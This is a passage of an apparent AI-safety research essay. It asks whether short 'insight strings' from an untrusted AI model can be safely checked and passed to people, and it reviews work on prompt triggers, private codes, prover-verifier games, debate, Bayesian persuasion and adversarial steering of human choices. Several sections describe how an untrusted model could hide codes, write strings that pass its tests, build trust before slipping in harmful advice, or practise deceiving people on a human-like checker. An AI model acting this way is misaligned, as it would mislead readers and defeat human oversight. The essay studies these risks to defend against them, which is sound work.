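The older evidence is much less favourable. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to choose a prompt one token at a time, rewarding it for how well a language model then did its task. The best prompts had only a few tokens and were often ungrammatical gibberish, but many of them also worked on language models that weren't used in the search. The researchers concluded that models may respond to prompts in shared ways that don't follow human language patterns.

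These prompts were short but not simple. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, five freely chosen tokens carry up to 78 bits, slightly more than the 74 bits in 20 tokens of ordinary English. A limit on length alone would let a string like this through.

RLPrompt used models from around 2019, before developers routinely trained models to follow instructions. GEPA's results suggest that modern models respond much better to plain English. The search method also affects how readable the strings are. In GEPA and ACE, a language model proposes each change in ordinary prose, so the text rarely becomes unreadable, whereas nothing in RLPrompt required the tokens to form a sentence. In the insight-string loop, the untrusted model would probably start by writing English, but long training on the score gain could push it towards whatever odd wording works best. Discarding strings to which a trusted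 language model assigns too low a probability would limit this drift.

*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a prompt's apparent meaning can have little to do with its effect. Its experiments used continuous prompts, which are lists of numbers that go into a model in place of words. A common way to interpret such a prompt is to find the word closest to each group of numbers. Some prompts worked well for one task even though their closest words spelled out an unrelated text, or even described a contradictory task. These prompts were at most about two percentage points less accurate than the best prompt of the same size. The result doesn't apply directly to insight strings, because people would read the actual tokens and not an approximation.

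Agrawal and colleagues provide more direct evidence that ordinary words can act as a trigger. They inverted GEPA's reward so that it searched for prompts that lower the score. The prompts had to be readable, keep all the instructions and not contradict the task. GEPA produced a prompt that added to the instructions that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. With this trivia included, GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%.

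GPT-5 Mini could still do the mathematics, but in most cases it copied out the placeholder that the prompt had put where the answer should go. If people had started with the trivia prompt by accident, a string such as "Replace the placeholder with your answer" might have raised the score by more than 60 points. The string would be short, readable and honest, but it would contain no insight. People should therefore get the best score they can from the checking model before they test any strings, because otherwise the first strings to pass will be ones that fix their own instructions.

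### Private codes

A string can also raise a model's score because the writer and the reader have come to share a code. The clearest examples come from rationale models, which researchers developed to make automatic decisions easier to explain. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced a design in which a selector picks out a few words from a review and a predictor guesses the rating from those words alone. The two networks are trained together to make the guess accurate. The selected words are meant to be the reasons for the rating.

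But the selector receives the whole review, so it can work out the rating itself and encode it in what it selects. It could select a comma from every good review and a full stop from every bad one. The predictor would learn what each mark stands for and predict the ratings accurately, but the selected "reasons" would explain nothing. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) described this failure and added a third network, which is trained to predict the rating from the words the selector left out. The selector is penalized if this network succeeds, because the omitted words must then include some of the real reasons.

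Language models can likewise pass information to one another in text that looks ordinary to people.

The simplest way to keep insight strings from becoming a code is to leave the checking model unchanged, because two models can develop a shared code when they are trained together. If only the untrusted model learns, it can still find phrases that happen to affect the checking model, but it can't change the checking model to respond to new ones. RLAD lacks this protection because it trains both models together. But RLAD's solver had to learn to use abstractions before they helped much, so an unchanged checking model may not benefit much from insight strings. People could address this by training the checking model to follow human-written advice, then freezing it before the untrusted model writes anything.

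### How to tell the causes apart

People can run several cheap tests on a string before anyone reads it.

One test is to compare the string with generic advice of the same length, such as "Work step by step and check your answer." If the string raises the score by 15 points and the best of a hundred generic sentences raises it by 12, most of the gain probably didn't require insight into the field.

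People can also have a trusted model reword the string and then test the new versions. The gain should mostly survive if it depends on the meaning and mostly disappear if it depends on the exact wording. The test can underrate a string that is useful because of one technical term, so the instructions should let the trusted model keep established terms. People can then read the best rewording instead of the original, which gives the untrusted model less control over the words.

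Testing a string on another company's model helps catch phrases that exploit one model's quirks. This test isn't enough on its own, because RLPrompt's results show that gibberish sometimes works across models too. A good string can also fail the test if the second model already applies the idea without help.

People can test whether a string gives the checking model new knowledge or only reminds it of something it knew by first running the model many times without the string. If it fails a question 64 times in a row, they can be 95% confident that its chance of success per attempt is below about 4.6%. If it then answers correctly half the time with the string, the string has done more than make it a little more careful. The test works poorly for questions with few possible answers, because a model that guesses often enough will be right by luck.

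Qu and colleagues report such figures for 90 visual puzzles. In one attempt, Qwen3-4B solved 14.0% of them without an abstraction and 18.0% with one. In 16 attempts without an abstraction, it solved 24.7% at least once. The abstractions therefore helped less than the extra attempts did, and reminders could explain all of the gain from 14.0% to 18.0%. With an abstraction and 16 attempts, the model solved 33.2%, so the abstractions made some puzzles considerably easier, though more unaided attempts might have solved those too.

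A stricter test for new knowledge uses facts that the checking model can't have seen. Gorischek's *Knowledge Compressor* describes a prototype that shortens technical articles while checking that a model can still answer questions from them. The prototype discards any question that the model can answer without the article. In one evaluation, it cut an article about an imaginary piece of software from 996 tokens to 480.

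That evaluation had 24 questions, so the shortened article uses 20 tokens per question. Roughly, then, a 20-token string has room for the answer to about one such question, though most of the questions ask for more than one detail and a better method might shorten the text further. A string that short that helps with 150 questions must contain a general idea, cue something the model already learned or act as a trigger, because it has no room for a separate fact for each question.

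| Test | New knowledge | Reminder | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic advice of the same length | Helps much less than the string | Helps about as much, if the reminder is a general one | Usually helps less than the string |
| Rewording | Gain survives | Gain survives | Gain mostly disappears |
| Checking model from another company | Gain survives, unless that model already knew | Gain survives if that model has the same weakness | Gain often shrinks |
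| Many unaided attempts | Model keeps failing | Model sometimes succeeds | Model sometimes succeeds |

The most valuable short strings will often look like reminders in this table. "Try a generating function" contains no information new to the checking model, so the model would sometimes have used one unaided. But generic advice such as "Check your arithmetic" wouldn't produce the same gain. People who wanted insight could therefore keep strings that still raise the score when reworded and that clearly beat generic advice, whether or not they contain new knowledge.

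If an untrusted model had information about these tests, it could try to write strings that pass them. The rewording test would be hard to pass with a trigger, because the model doesn't control the new wording.

### An opponent who tries to mislead

Another way to prevent private codes is to add an opponent. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*. The names come from the theory of computation, where Merlin is a powerful but untrusted prover and Arthur is a verifier with limited abilities.

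Suppose Arthur must decide from one small patch of a photo whether it shows a dog or a cat, and Merlin chooses the patch to help him get the right answer. Without an opponent, they could agree on a code in which a blue patch means "dog" and a green patch means "cat". Many photos of either animal contain some blue and some green, so Arthur would usually get the right answer, but the patch wouldn't explain what makes the photo one of a dog or a cat.

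Morgana, the opponent, chooses patches to make Arthur give the wrong answer. Arthur may also say "don't know", which doesn't count as a win for Morgana. If Arthur takes blue to mean "dog", Morgana only has to find some blue in a photo of a cat. So Arthur learns to ignore blue, and Merlin has to show something common in photos of dogs and rare in photos of cats, such as a dog's nose.

A short calculation shows what this achieves. Let e be the fraction of photos for which Merlin fails to get the right answer from Arthur, and m the fraction for which Morgana can get the wrong one. Assume that both fractions are the same for dogs and cats, that there are equally many photos of each, and that Morgana never misses a patch that would fool Arthur. Call a patch convincing if it makes Arthur say "dog". At least 1 − e of the dog photos contain a convincing patch, while at most m of the cat photos do.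 If a photo contains a convincing patch, the probability that it shows a dog is therefore at least

(1 − e) / (1 − e + m).

If e and m are both 5%, this is 95%. People can measure both fractions by running the game on photos with known labels, without needing to understand how Merlin or Arthur works.

The bound applies to convincing patches as a group, and a single patch can be much weaker evidence. For example, suppose a data set has 100 dog photos, each with its own convincing patch, and 100 cat photos, one of which contains all 100 patches. Morgana can fool Arthur with one cat photo in 100, so m is 1%. But each patch appears in exactly one dog photo and one cat photo, so on its own it is no evidence either way. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a guarantee for individual features that includes a term for how severe this problem is in a data set. The guarantee also allows for a Morgana who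 sometimes misses a patch, as long as she isn't too much worse than Merlin at finding them.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei tried a similar game in *AI safety via debate* (2018), using images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small classifier that could see only a few pixels of each image. Two players who saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't lie about their values.

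| Pixels the judge saw | Accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy with pixels from the debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

An image has 784 pixels, so choosing one takes about 9.6 bits, and the four-pixel debate involves about 38 bits of choice. The player trying to mislead the judge chooses half of those bits, yet accuracy still rose by 37 points. This is because a player who wants the judge to mistake an 8 for a 3, for example, can reveal only pixels that the two digits share, while the honest player can answer with one pixel from the left side of the 8, where a 3 would be blank. The result is encouraging for the idea that a few well-chosen bits can inform a weak judge even when a dishonest player chooses half of them.

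For insight strings, a second capable model could play Morgana's role by writing strings of the same length that push the checking model towards wrong answers. People would then look for a checking model whose score rises with good strings but rarely falls with bad ones. GPT-5 Mini would have failed this test badly, since the trivia prompt lowered its score by 66 points. The opponent could also write a short reply to each insight string, and the checking model would read both before taking the benchmark. A hostile reply should reduce the gain from a real method less than the gain from a trigger. Only the checking model would need to see the reply, so people wouldn't have to read any more untrusted text.

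The guarantees don't carry over, however. A patch comes from the photo and a pixel has a definite value, but a string can contain any claim. The opponent would also be a capable model that people may have no reason to trust, and it could hold back if it shared the writer's aims. Even an honest opponent would be rewarded for lowering the benchmark score, so it would have no reason to object to a string that helps the checking model solve every problem but also contains one piece of dangerous advice for human readers.

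## Does what helps a weaker model also help people?

Suppose a string has passed every test so far: it raised the checking model's score on new questions, did so in several rewordings, and clearly beat generic advice. People still don't know whether reading it will help them. sudo's write-up only expresses the hope that the string will improve human performance as it did the model's.

The assumption doesn't have to hold for every string. Let r be the share of passing strings that would also help the people who read them:

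r = P(helps a person | passes on the checking model).

If a fraction r of the passing strings help people, readers have to read about 1/r strings for each one that helps. With k bits per string, each useful insight requires k/r bits from the untrusted model. For 74-bit strings, that is 148 bits if r is one half and 7,400 bits if r is one in a hundred. A low r therefore uses more of the bit budget as well as more of the readers' time.

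The test also has to do better than chance, so r must be clearly higher than the share of failing strings that help people. If one in ten passing strings helps people, and the same is true of failing strings, people might as well pick strings at random.

None of the studies below measures either share for short strings. The closest one taught people with chess puzzles instead of text.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

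AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, taught itself chess without studying human games and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that human players don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations and comparing them. The researchers recorded the neural network's internal activity along the continuation it preferred and along some that it rated lower. They then looked for a vector v, a list of numbers with one entry per unit of the network, that satisfied

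v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity on the preferred line and z⁻ the activity on a worse one. (For a plan whose point is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) Among the vectors that satisfied these conditions, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero and so strips out whatever the plan doesn't need.

Each vector is a candidate concept without a name or description, but a program can search for other positions where the same vector separates the good plan from the bad ones. Those positions become puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

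The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts in a way that resembles the insight-string loop. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's puzzles. They trained this student on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Students trained instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. With a good concept, 50 passes through a small set of puzzles taught the student as much about the concept's positions as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

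The researchers then filtered for novelty by checking whether they could reconstruct each concept better from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on games between grandmasters. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

All four players held or had held world championship titles. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

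| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

### What four players can show

Every player improved, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. It also reports that scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If the concepts are independent, any set of changes that fits those counts and adds up to 11 puzzles has a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, unless the researchers calculated the error in some other way. Player 1 also accounts for nearly half of the gain.

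A bigger problem is that the study describes no control group of players. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might simply start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players look for non-obvious moves anyway. That is plausible, but they could have checked by teaching some of the players from random AlphaZero positions, as they did with some of the student networks, provided the world champions had time. They call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

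We can't read r off this study. Of the 13 concepts that a weaker network could learn, eight (about 62%) also brought gains for a person, but some of those gains were probably luck. The players also never studied any concept that had failed the network test, so we don't know whether those concepts would have taught them less. The table above could look the same even if the network test were useless as a guide to what people can learn.

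The student network was also unusually closely related to the teacher, since it was an earlier version of the same program. It learned by changing its internal settings, whereas the checking model only reads. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) caution in the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, that teaching an AI may differ from teaching people.

Even so, this is the best evidence that the human step can work at all. A procedure that involved no human judgement about chess picked out ideas, and some of the world's strongest players probably learned a few of them quickly.

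### Solutions written for a small verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues had earlier tested a different kind of transfer on people in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They wanted models to write solutions that people could check, so they trained a large model to convince a small one and tested whether this helped people too.

The large model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems, and the small one, the verifier, scored how convincing each solution was. The prover was rewarded most for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role, and with wrong solutions in its sneaky role. At the start of each round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including sneaky ones, so that it learned to catch them. Then they trained the prover against this verifier. People paid to judge the solutions had 45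 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It got more problems right than any other version, but its solutions grew longer, included several approaches to each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. The judges became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

Training against the verifier had the opposite effect. Over the rounds, the judges became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before this training, and they were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than those of the prover trained only for right answers, a loss of accuracy the researchers call a "legibility tax".

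Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that text optimised for a small model became easier for people. The result is encouraging for insight strings because it suggests that small models and people have trouble with some of the same things. A string in the loop also scores well only if a model other than the untrusted one that wrote it manages to use it.

Deception seems to carry over as well. In later rounds, the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and the judges caught fewer of them. This comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, so it may not hold up. If it does, it's a problem for the scheme, because a checking model similar enough to people to predict what helps them may also be similar enough for the untrusted model to use as practice for misleading them.

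Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable, and the solutions were weak and hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't get better at resisting tricks. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that training would have worked in these two cases with other settings. Still, anyone building the insight-string loop should probably try checking models of several sizes, because a string that helps a model of one size may not help people.

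The judges in this study only had to say whether a solution was right. Nobody tested whether reading it helped them solve the next problem. People can check a solution without learning how to find one. For example, anyone can check that 83 × 97 is 8,051, but seeing the factors doesn't teach them how to factor a number. An insight string has to help people solve new problems in fields where they are stuck, which is harder than helping them check solutions to school problems.

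### The cost of writing for a weaker reader

The legibility tax matters for insight strings because the best idea may not be the most usable one. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. They first train a solver only to be correct, then stop training it. A second model, the translator, learns to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a weaker system can check, without changing the answer. They set this up as a game whose equilibria, where no player gains by changing its strategy, correspond to translators that are both faithful and checkable.

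People could extend the rewording test by having a second model put each successful string into words that suit a particular reader. But an equilibrium describes where perfect training would end up, and real training may not get there. Choosing the translator is also difficult, because a trusted model may be too weak to understand the idea and a stronger one may not be trustworthy.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito measured how useful strong models' reasoning is to weak ones. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic questions from a law school admissions test. They gave a small model increasingly long opening sections of each piece, had it finish the problem each time and recorded how often it succeeded.

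The paper's abstract says that the reasoning of the highest-performing and most efficient models helped least, but its results are more mixed. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, and its reasoning ranked 11th for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking was third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, and DeepSeek-R1, about as accurate as Kimi, was third for helpfulness. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness. The overall rankings in its main table give only about −0.17, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 12 models.

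Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest reasoning, averaging 686 tokens, and ranked seventh for helpfulness. OpenReasoning-32B used more than eight times as many tokens and ranked second. Magistral-Small was also among the briefest and ranked last. A capable model that writes briefly leaves out steps that it doesn't need but a weaker reader may.

A 20-token string omits nearly every step of an argument, and the checking model may be better than a person at reconstructing the missing steps. The model is "weaker" only by comparison with the untrusted model, and in some fields it could know more than most of the people who will read the string. A string could then pass the check because the model reconstructed an argument that human readers can't.

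### Strategies that people keep

People may learn something useful from a machine and later lose it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (2025) studied this in groups of players arranged in generations, where later players could learn from earlier ones. It compared 15 all-human groups with 15 groups that also included machine players.

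The best strategy was very hard for people to find. Of the 600 participants in the human-only groups, one discovered it, and four others learned it from that person. The other 14 groups never found it. In nine of the 15 mixed groups, human players learned it in every generation, including those long after the machines were gone.

The human-only groups make this a much cleaner comparison than the chess study. If machine players made no difference, a gap at least this large between the two sets of groups would occur by chance in about 1 in 200 experiments. Almost nobody could discover the strategy, but many people could learn it from someone who knew it. An insight string is most valuable for ideas like this, because a hint won't help much if an idea is as hard to learn as it is to discover.

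However, in six of the 15 mixed groups, at least one generation of people failed to learn the strategy. The strategy was also a whole way of playing, learned from other players, which may be easier to pick up than a sentence. The experiment gives a reason to be careful about who reads a string, because readers will pass on what they have learned to people who never saw the string and don't know that it came from an untrusted model. A bad idea could presumably keep spreading after the model is gone, as the good strategy did.

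*Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which studies one-line tips for people, uses a game that is closer to what the scheme needs. Each player manages a burger kitchen and assigns tasks to a chef, a sous-chef and a server. The workers differ in skill, and the player finds out how much only by watching how long they take on tasks. In a second version, the player has only the sous-chef and the server. The researchers chose a game whose best strategy they could compute, so they could measure how far each person falls short of it.

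This would be a good place to measure r without anyone reading untrusted text. Trusted people could write a hundred one-line tips for the game. A checking model would play with each tip in its context, and separate groups of people would play with the same tips. If most tips that raise the model's score also raise people's scores, the assumption holds for this game. Having people play the second version afterwards would also show what they had learned. The tip "Leave all the cooking to the chef" might help a lot until the chef is away, but a tip about how to find out who is fast would still be useful then.

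### What could break the link

One obvious danger is that the checking model and the human readers may know different things. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tried to detect familiar human ideas, such as control of the centre, in a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Their accuracy was up to 85% in the early layers, which process the position first, but between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which are responsible for the network's better play. So this network seems to start with distinctions that people make and move on to others that they don't.

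Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so the gap between what helps a weaker model and what helps people may be smaller for them than for a chess network. A string can still rely on a term or result that the model has seen in training and the reader doesn't know, but this is easy to fix if the earlier rules about what readers may consult allow the reader to look it up.

The difference in working memory between models and people is harder to correct. A model can write thousands of words of rough work and refer back to any of it. The advice "list every case and test each one" could raise its score considerably, but a person given the same advice would give up after twenty cases or write a program, and wouldn't understand the problem better either way. AlphaZero's plans also demand a lot of working memory. One line in the chess study runs to 23 moves, counting both sides,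 before White's advantage becomes clear, and the first move only makes sense in light of the last few.

People could screen out some of these strings by limiting how much rough work the checking model may write during the benchmark. A string that helps only when the model can work through hundreds of cases would then fail. The limit would also reject good ideas that take a long time to apply, so it would make sense to test each string with and without the limit.

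Some skills are hard to put into words. Schut and colleagues describe one of AlphaZero's concepts as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that any such label oversimplifies. In their example, most players would capture a pawn or piece on h5 with a rook to continue an attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The eight-word description would easily fit in an insight string, but reading it seems very unlikely to lead anyone to the queen move.

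The grandmasters learned from examples, which take many bits to write out. A chessboard has 64 squares, each either empty or occupied by one of 12 kinds of piece, so a position takes up to 237 bits. The four puzzles for one concept take up to about 950 bits, not counting AlphaZero's solutions. A more efficient code would need fewer, but a limit of 74 bits would still be very tight. The length limit may therefore rule out the only form of teaching that this study found to work.

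Good advice can also look wrong, especially to experts. In another of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved the bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5 and retreats to e3 only after Black attacks it with a pawn. The detour seems pointless, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king. This lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later, and without the weakness White would be lost. Chess players learn early that a queen is worth nine points and those two pieces only six. The grandmaster who worked on this concept called the idea useful but "not natural".

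Experts may reject such an idea even when it occurs to them. Schut and colleagues report in the preprint that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then didn't choose it. Knowing the score gain would help readers of insight strings take odd advice seriously, but it would also make them more likely to follow odd advice that is harmful. It would give experts a reason to ignore their feeling that something is wrong, which is one of the few safeguards left at this stage.

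### New words for machine ideas

If a machine has a concept that people lack, one option is to name the concept. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts and will need new words (neologisms) to talk to each other. A good neologism must be general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to convey a precise meaning.

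As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that let them control the length of its answers and another that made its answers more varied. This shows that people can steer a model with new words they teach it. Insight strings would instead require people to learn a word for a concept that only the model has, which the demonstration doesn't test.

A new word would help only after someone had taught readers what it means, probably with examples like the chess puzzles. A string could then refer to the whole idea in a few tokens. This would make short strings much more useful but the length limit less protective, since each new word increases what the untrusted model can convey in the same number of bits. Words that the untrusted model had defined itself would be particularly risky, because people couldn't be sure they had understood everything a word was meant to convey.

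The untrusted model may be able to send examples in fewer bits by choosing existing ones instead of writing its own. If people already have a large collection of problems with trusted solutions, the model could point to the ones that illustrate its idea. Choosing four puzzles from an archive of 10,000 takes about 49 bits, fewer than the 74 bits in 20 tokens of ordinary English. The reader would study four problems that the model had no part in writing and try to see what they have in common. Before that, a program could test the choice by giving the four worked examples to the checking model and measuring its score on new problems, as the loop does with strings.

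This version would keep most of what worked for the grandmasters, within a budget that people might accept. But it can only teach ideas that some problem in the archive already illustrates, and it relies on the reader to spot a pattern that nobody has named. Schut and colleagues admit that even with AlphaZero's solutions, it wasn't always clear to them what two puzzles for the same concept had in common.

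## How far can a short message steer the person who reads it?

The string an untrusted model chooses also determines what its readers will think about next. The earlier counting argument covers how many messages the model can choose from, but not how much one message can affect a reader. Economists have studied how much someone can influence another person's decision just by controlling what that person learns. In the best-known example, one bit has a large effect on a reader who is perfectly rational and knows the sender has other aims.

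### One bit from a prosecutor

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who wants to reach the right verdict and thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor orders an investigation that always finds the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants.

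The prosecutor can double this rate by ordering a less accurate investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it reports "guilty" for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A defendant reported as guilty is therefore exactly as likely to be guilty as innocent. The theory assumes that the judge convicts at these even odds, and a slightly more accurate investigation would give her a positive reason to. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

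The prosecutor hasn't lied. The law makes him report the full result, and the judge knows how the investigation works. She can't do better than follow the report, but following it gives her the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

The only constraint on the prosecutor is that the judge's final beliefs must average out to her starting belief. Here she ends at 50% in 60 of 100 cases and at 0% in the other 40, which averages to the 30% she started with. If she starts at probability p and convicts only when her belief reaches a higher threshold t, he can get a conviction rate of at most p/t.

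| Probability of guilt the judge requires | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 30.3 | 0.3 |

A research group that adopts a tool as soon as it seems more likely to be safe than not is in the first judge's position. If the group insists on 99% confidence, a sender can hardly mislead it in this way, but the group will also ignore good tools backed by only decent evidence.

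### When nothing binds the sender

This result depends on the sender following a known rule. An untrusted model isn't bound by such a rule, and readers don't know how it chooses its strings. If the prosecutor could report whatever he liked, he would always say "guilty", the judge would ignore him, and the conviction rate would go back to 0%.

Economists call messages like these cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending them and the receiver can't verify them. In the standard analysis, published in 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found that a sender whose aims partly match the receiver's can still convey some information, but only roughly.

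Suppose a project's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. People want to fund it at its value, but their adviser always wants them to give 10 more. If the adviser names a number, people should expect it to be inflated. The most the adviser can credibly say is whether the value is above or below 30. People who hear "below" fund the project at 15, the average of that range, and people who hear "above" fund it at 65. If the adviser knows the value is exactly 30, it wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to lie. If the adviser wanted people to give at least 25 more than the value, it couldn't credibly convey anything.

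*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses cases in between, where a report follows the announced rule with some probability, the sender chooses it otherwise, and the receiver can't tell which has happened. In the prosecutor's case, he always chooses "guilty" when he can. The judge convicts only if innocent defendants are reported guilty at most three times in seven, so reports must follow the rule at least four times in seven, or about 57% of the time. If they do, the prosecutor can still get convictions in 60% of cases by making the honest reports stricter, but below that level he gets none.

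In the insight-string loop, the untrusted model's string has to raise a benchmark score, which the model can't simply assert. The benchmark doesn't test any other claim in the string, such as a recommendation of a particular program, so a perfectly rational reader would give that recommendation no weight. But someone who has just seen the string raise the score by 15 points might well trust all of it.

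The theory assumes a reader who reacts to information "in a rational (Bayesian) manner" (Kamenica 2019) and understands how the sender produced it. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong discussion that applies the theory to persuasive AI, one participant objects that listing all the relevant states of the world would usually be practically impossible. The theory is therefore better at showing that short messages can have large effects than at predicting their size for real readers.

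### How many messages a persuader needs

The prosecutor needs only two messages because there are only two verdicts. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) covers senders with a limited number of messages. The limit matters only if there are fewer messages than actions the receiver can take, and also fewer than possible states of the world. If readers are choosing among 1,024 research directions, ten bits give the sender one message per direction, which is enough to persuade as well as a sender with unlimited messages could. A 20-token limit therefore doesn't restrict the sender.

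The prosecutor needs less than one bit per decision. Before the report, the judge's uncertainty about guilt is 0.88 bits. Afterwards, it is one bit in the 60% of cases where she hears "guilty" and zero in the rest, which averages 0.6 bits. So the report gives her only about 0.28 bits of information about guilt.

*Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) proves that a sender with many separate decisions to influence can gain by linking them in one code. For 1,000 defendants, the prosecutor would need roughly 281 bits to get close to the 60% rate, and an unrestricted 20-token string holds 340. This is a theoretical limit, because the judge would have to know the code and the prosecutor would have to be bound by it. An English sentence couldn't do anything like this. Still, the result shows that a message's length limits how many decisions a sender can influence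 much more than it limits the effect on any one of them.

### Steering people through payouts

In the experiment closest to a hostile AI with a very narrow channel, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, 2020) trained programs to steer people in simple games without using words. They recorded how people normally played a game, then trained a small neural network to predict people's choices. Another program, the adversary, practised against this network until it could steer the network's choices, then played against new people.

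In the main game, a player repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay out. Its goal was to make the player prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 payouts to each. The 157 players picked the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a player with no preference.

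The adversary did this through timing. It first paid out on the target until the player settled there, then assigned the other square's payouts to rounds in which the player was unlikely to choose it. For players who switched after a disappointment, it put a payout on the other square when they had just tried it without success and were about to return to the target. Most players never saw many of the payouts that would have changed their minds.

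| Game | What the adversary decided | Limit on the adversary | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares, about 100 choices | Which squares would pay out | 25 payouts for each square | 70% of choices went to the target, against 50% for a player with no preference |
| Pressing a key for one shape but not another, 350 trials | The order of the shapes | Fixed number of each shape, and no information about the player | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
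| Investing money with a partner, 10 rounds | How much of the tripled investment to repay | Five possible repayments per round | The adversary earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random |

Only the first game steers people purely through payouts. The investment game is closer to a series of insight strings. The adversary repaid generously at first to win the investor's trust, then sharply reduced its repayments and gave back nothing in the last round. Its ten repayments, each chosen from five options, carry only about 23 bits in total. An untrusted model could send several excellent insights before a harmful one, and its record would make people less careful when the harmful one arrived.

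All of these effects built up over many rounds. A player in the first game received at most one bit per choice, or 100 bits in total, about as much as 27 tokens of fluent English. But the bits arrived one at a time, and the adversary could see how the player reacted to each, which isn't possible with a single string.

Simulations give a rough idea of how much an adversary gains by reacting to the learner's choices. *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which introduced the game, tested payout schedules that were fixed in advance. The best schedule for a standard simulated learner got it to choose the target 64% of the time. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained could react, and it reached 73.4% against the same kind of learner. The fixed schedule therefore had about 60% of the adaptive adversary's effect above chance. A fixed schedule designed with the wrong theory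 of how the learner worked reached only 53%.

A good model of the target clearly matters. Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary on a network that imitated people. It managed 76.4% against that network, and about three-quarters of its effect above chance carried over to real people. An adversary trained on the standard simulated learner reached only about 58% against the same network. This adds to the earlier worry that the untrusted model could use a checking model that closely resembles people to practise misleading them.

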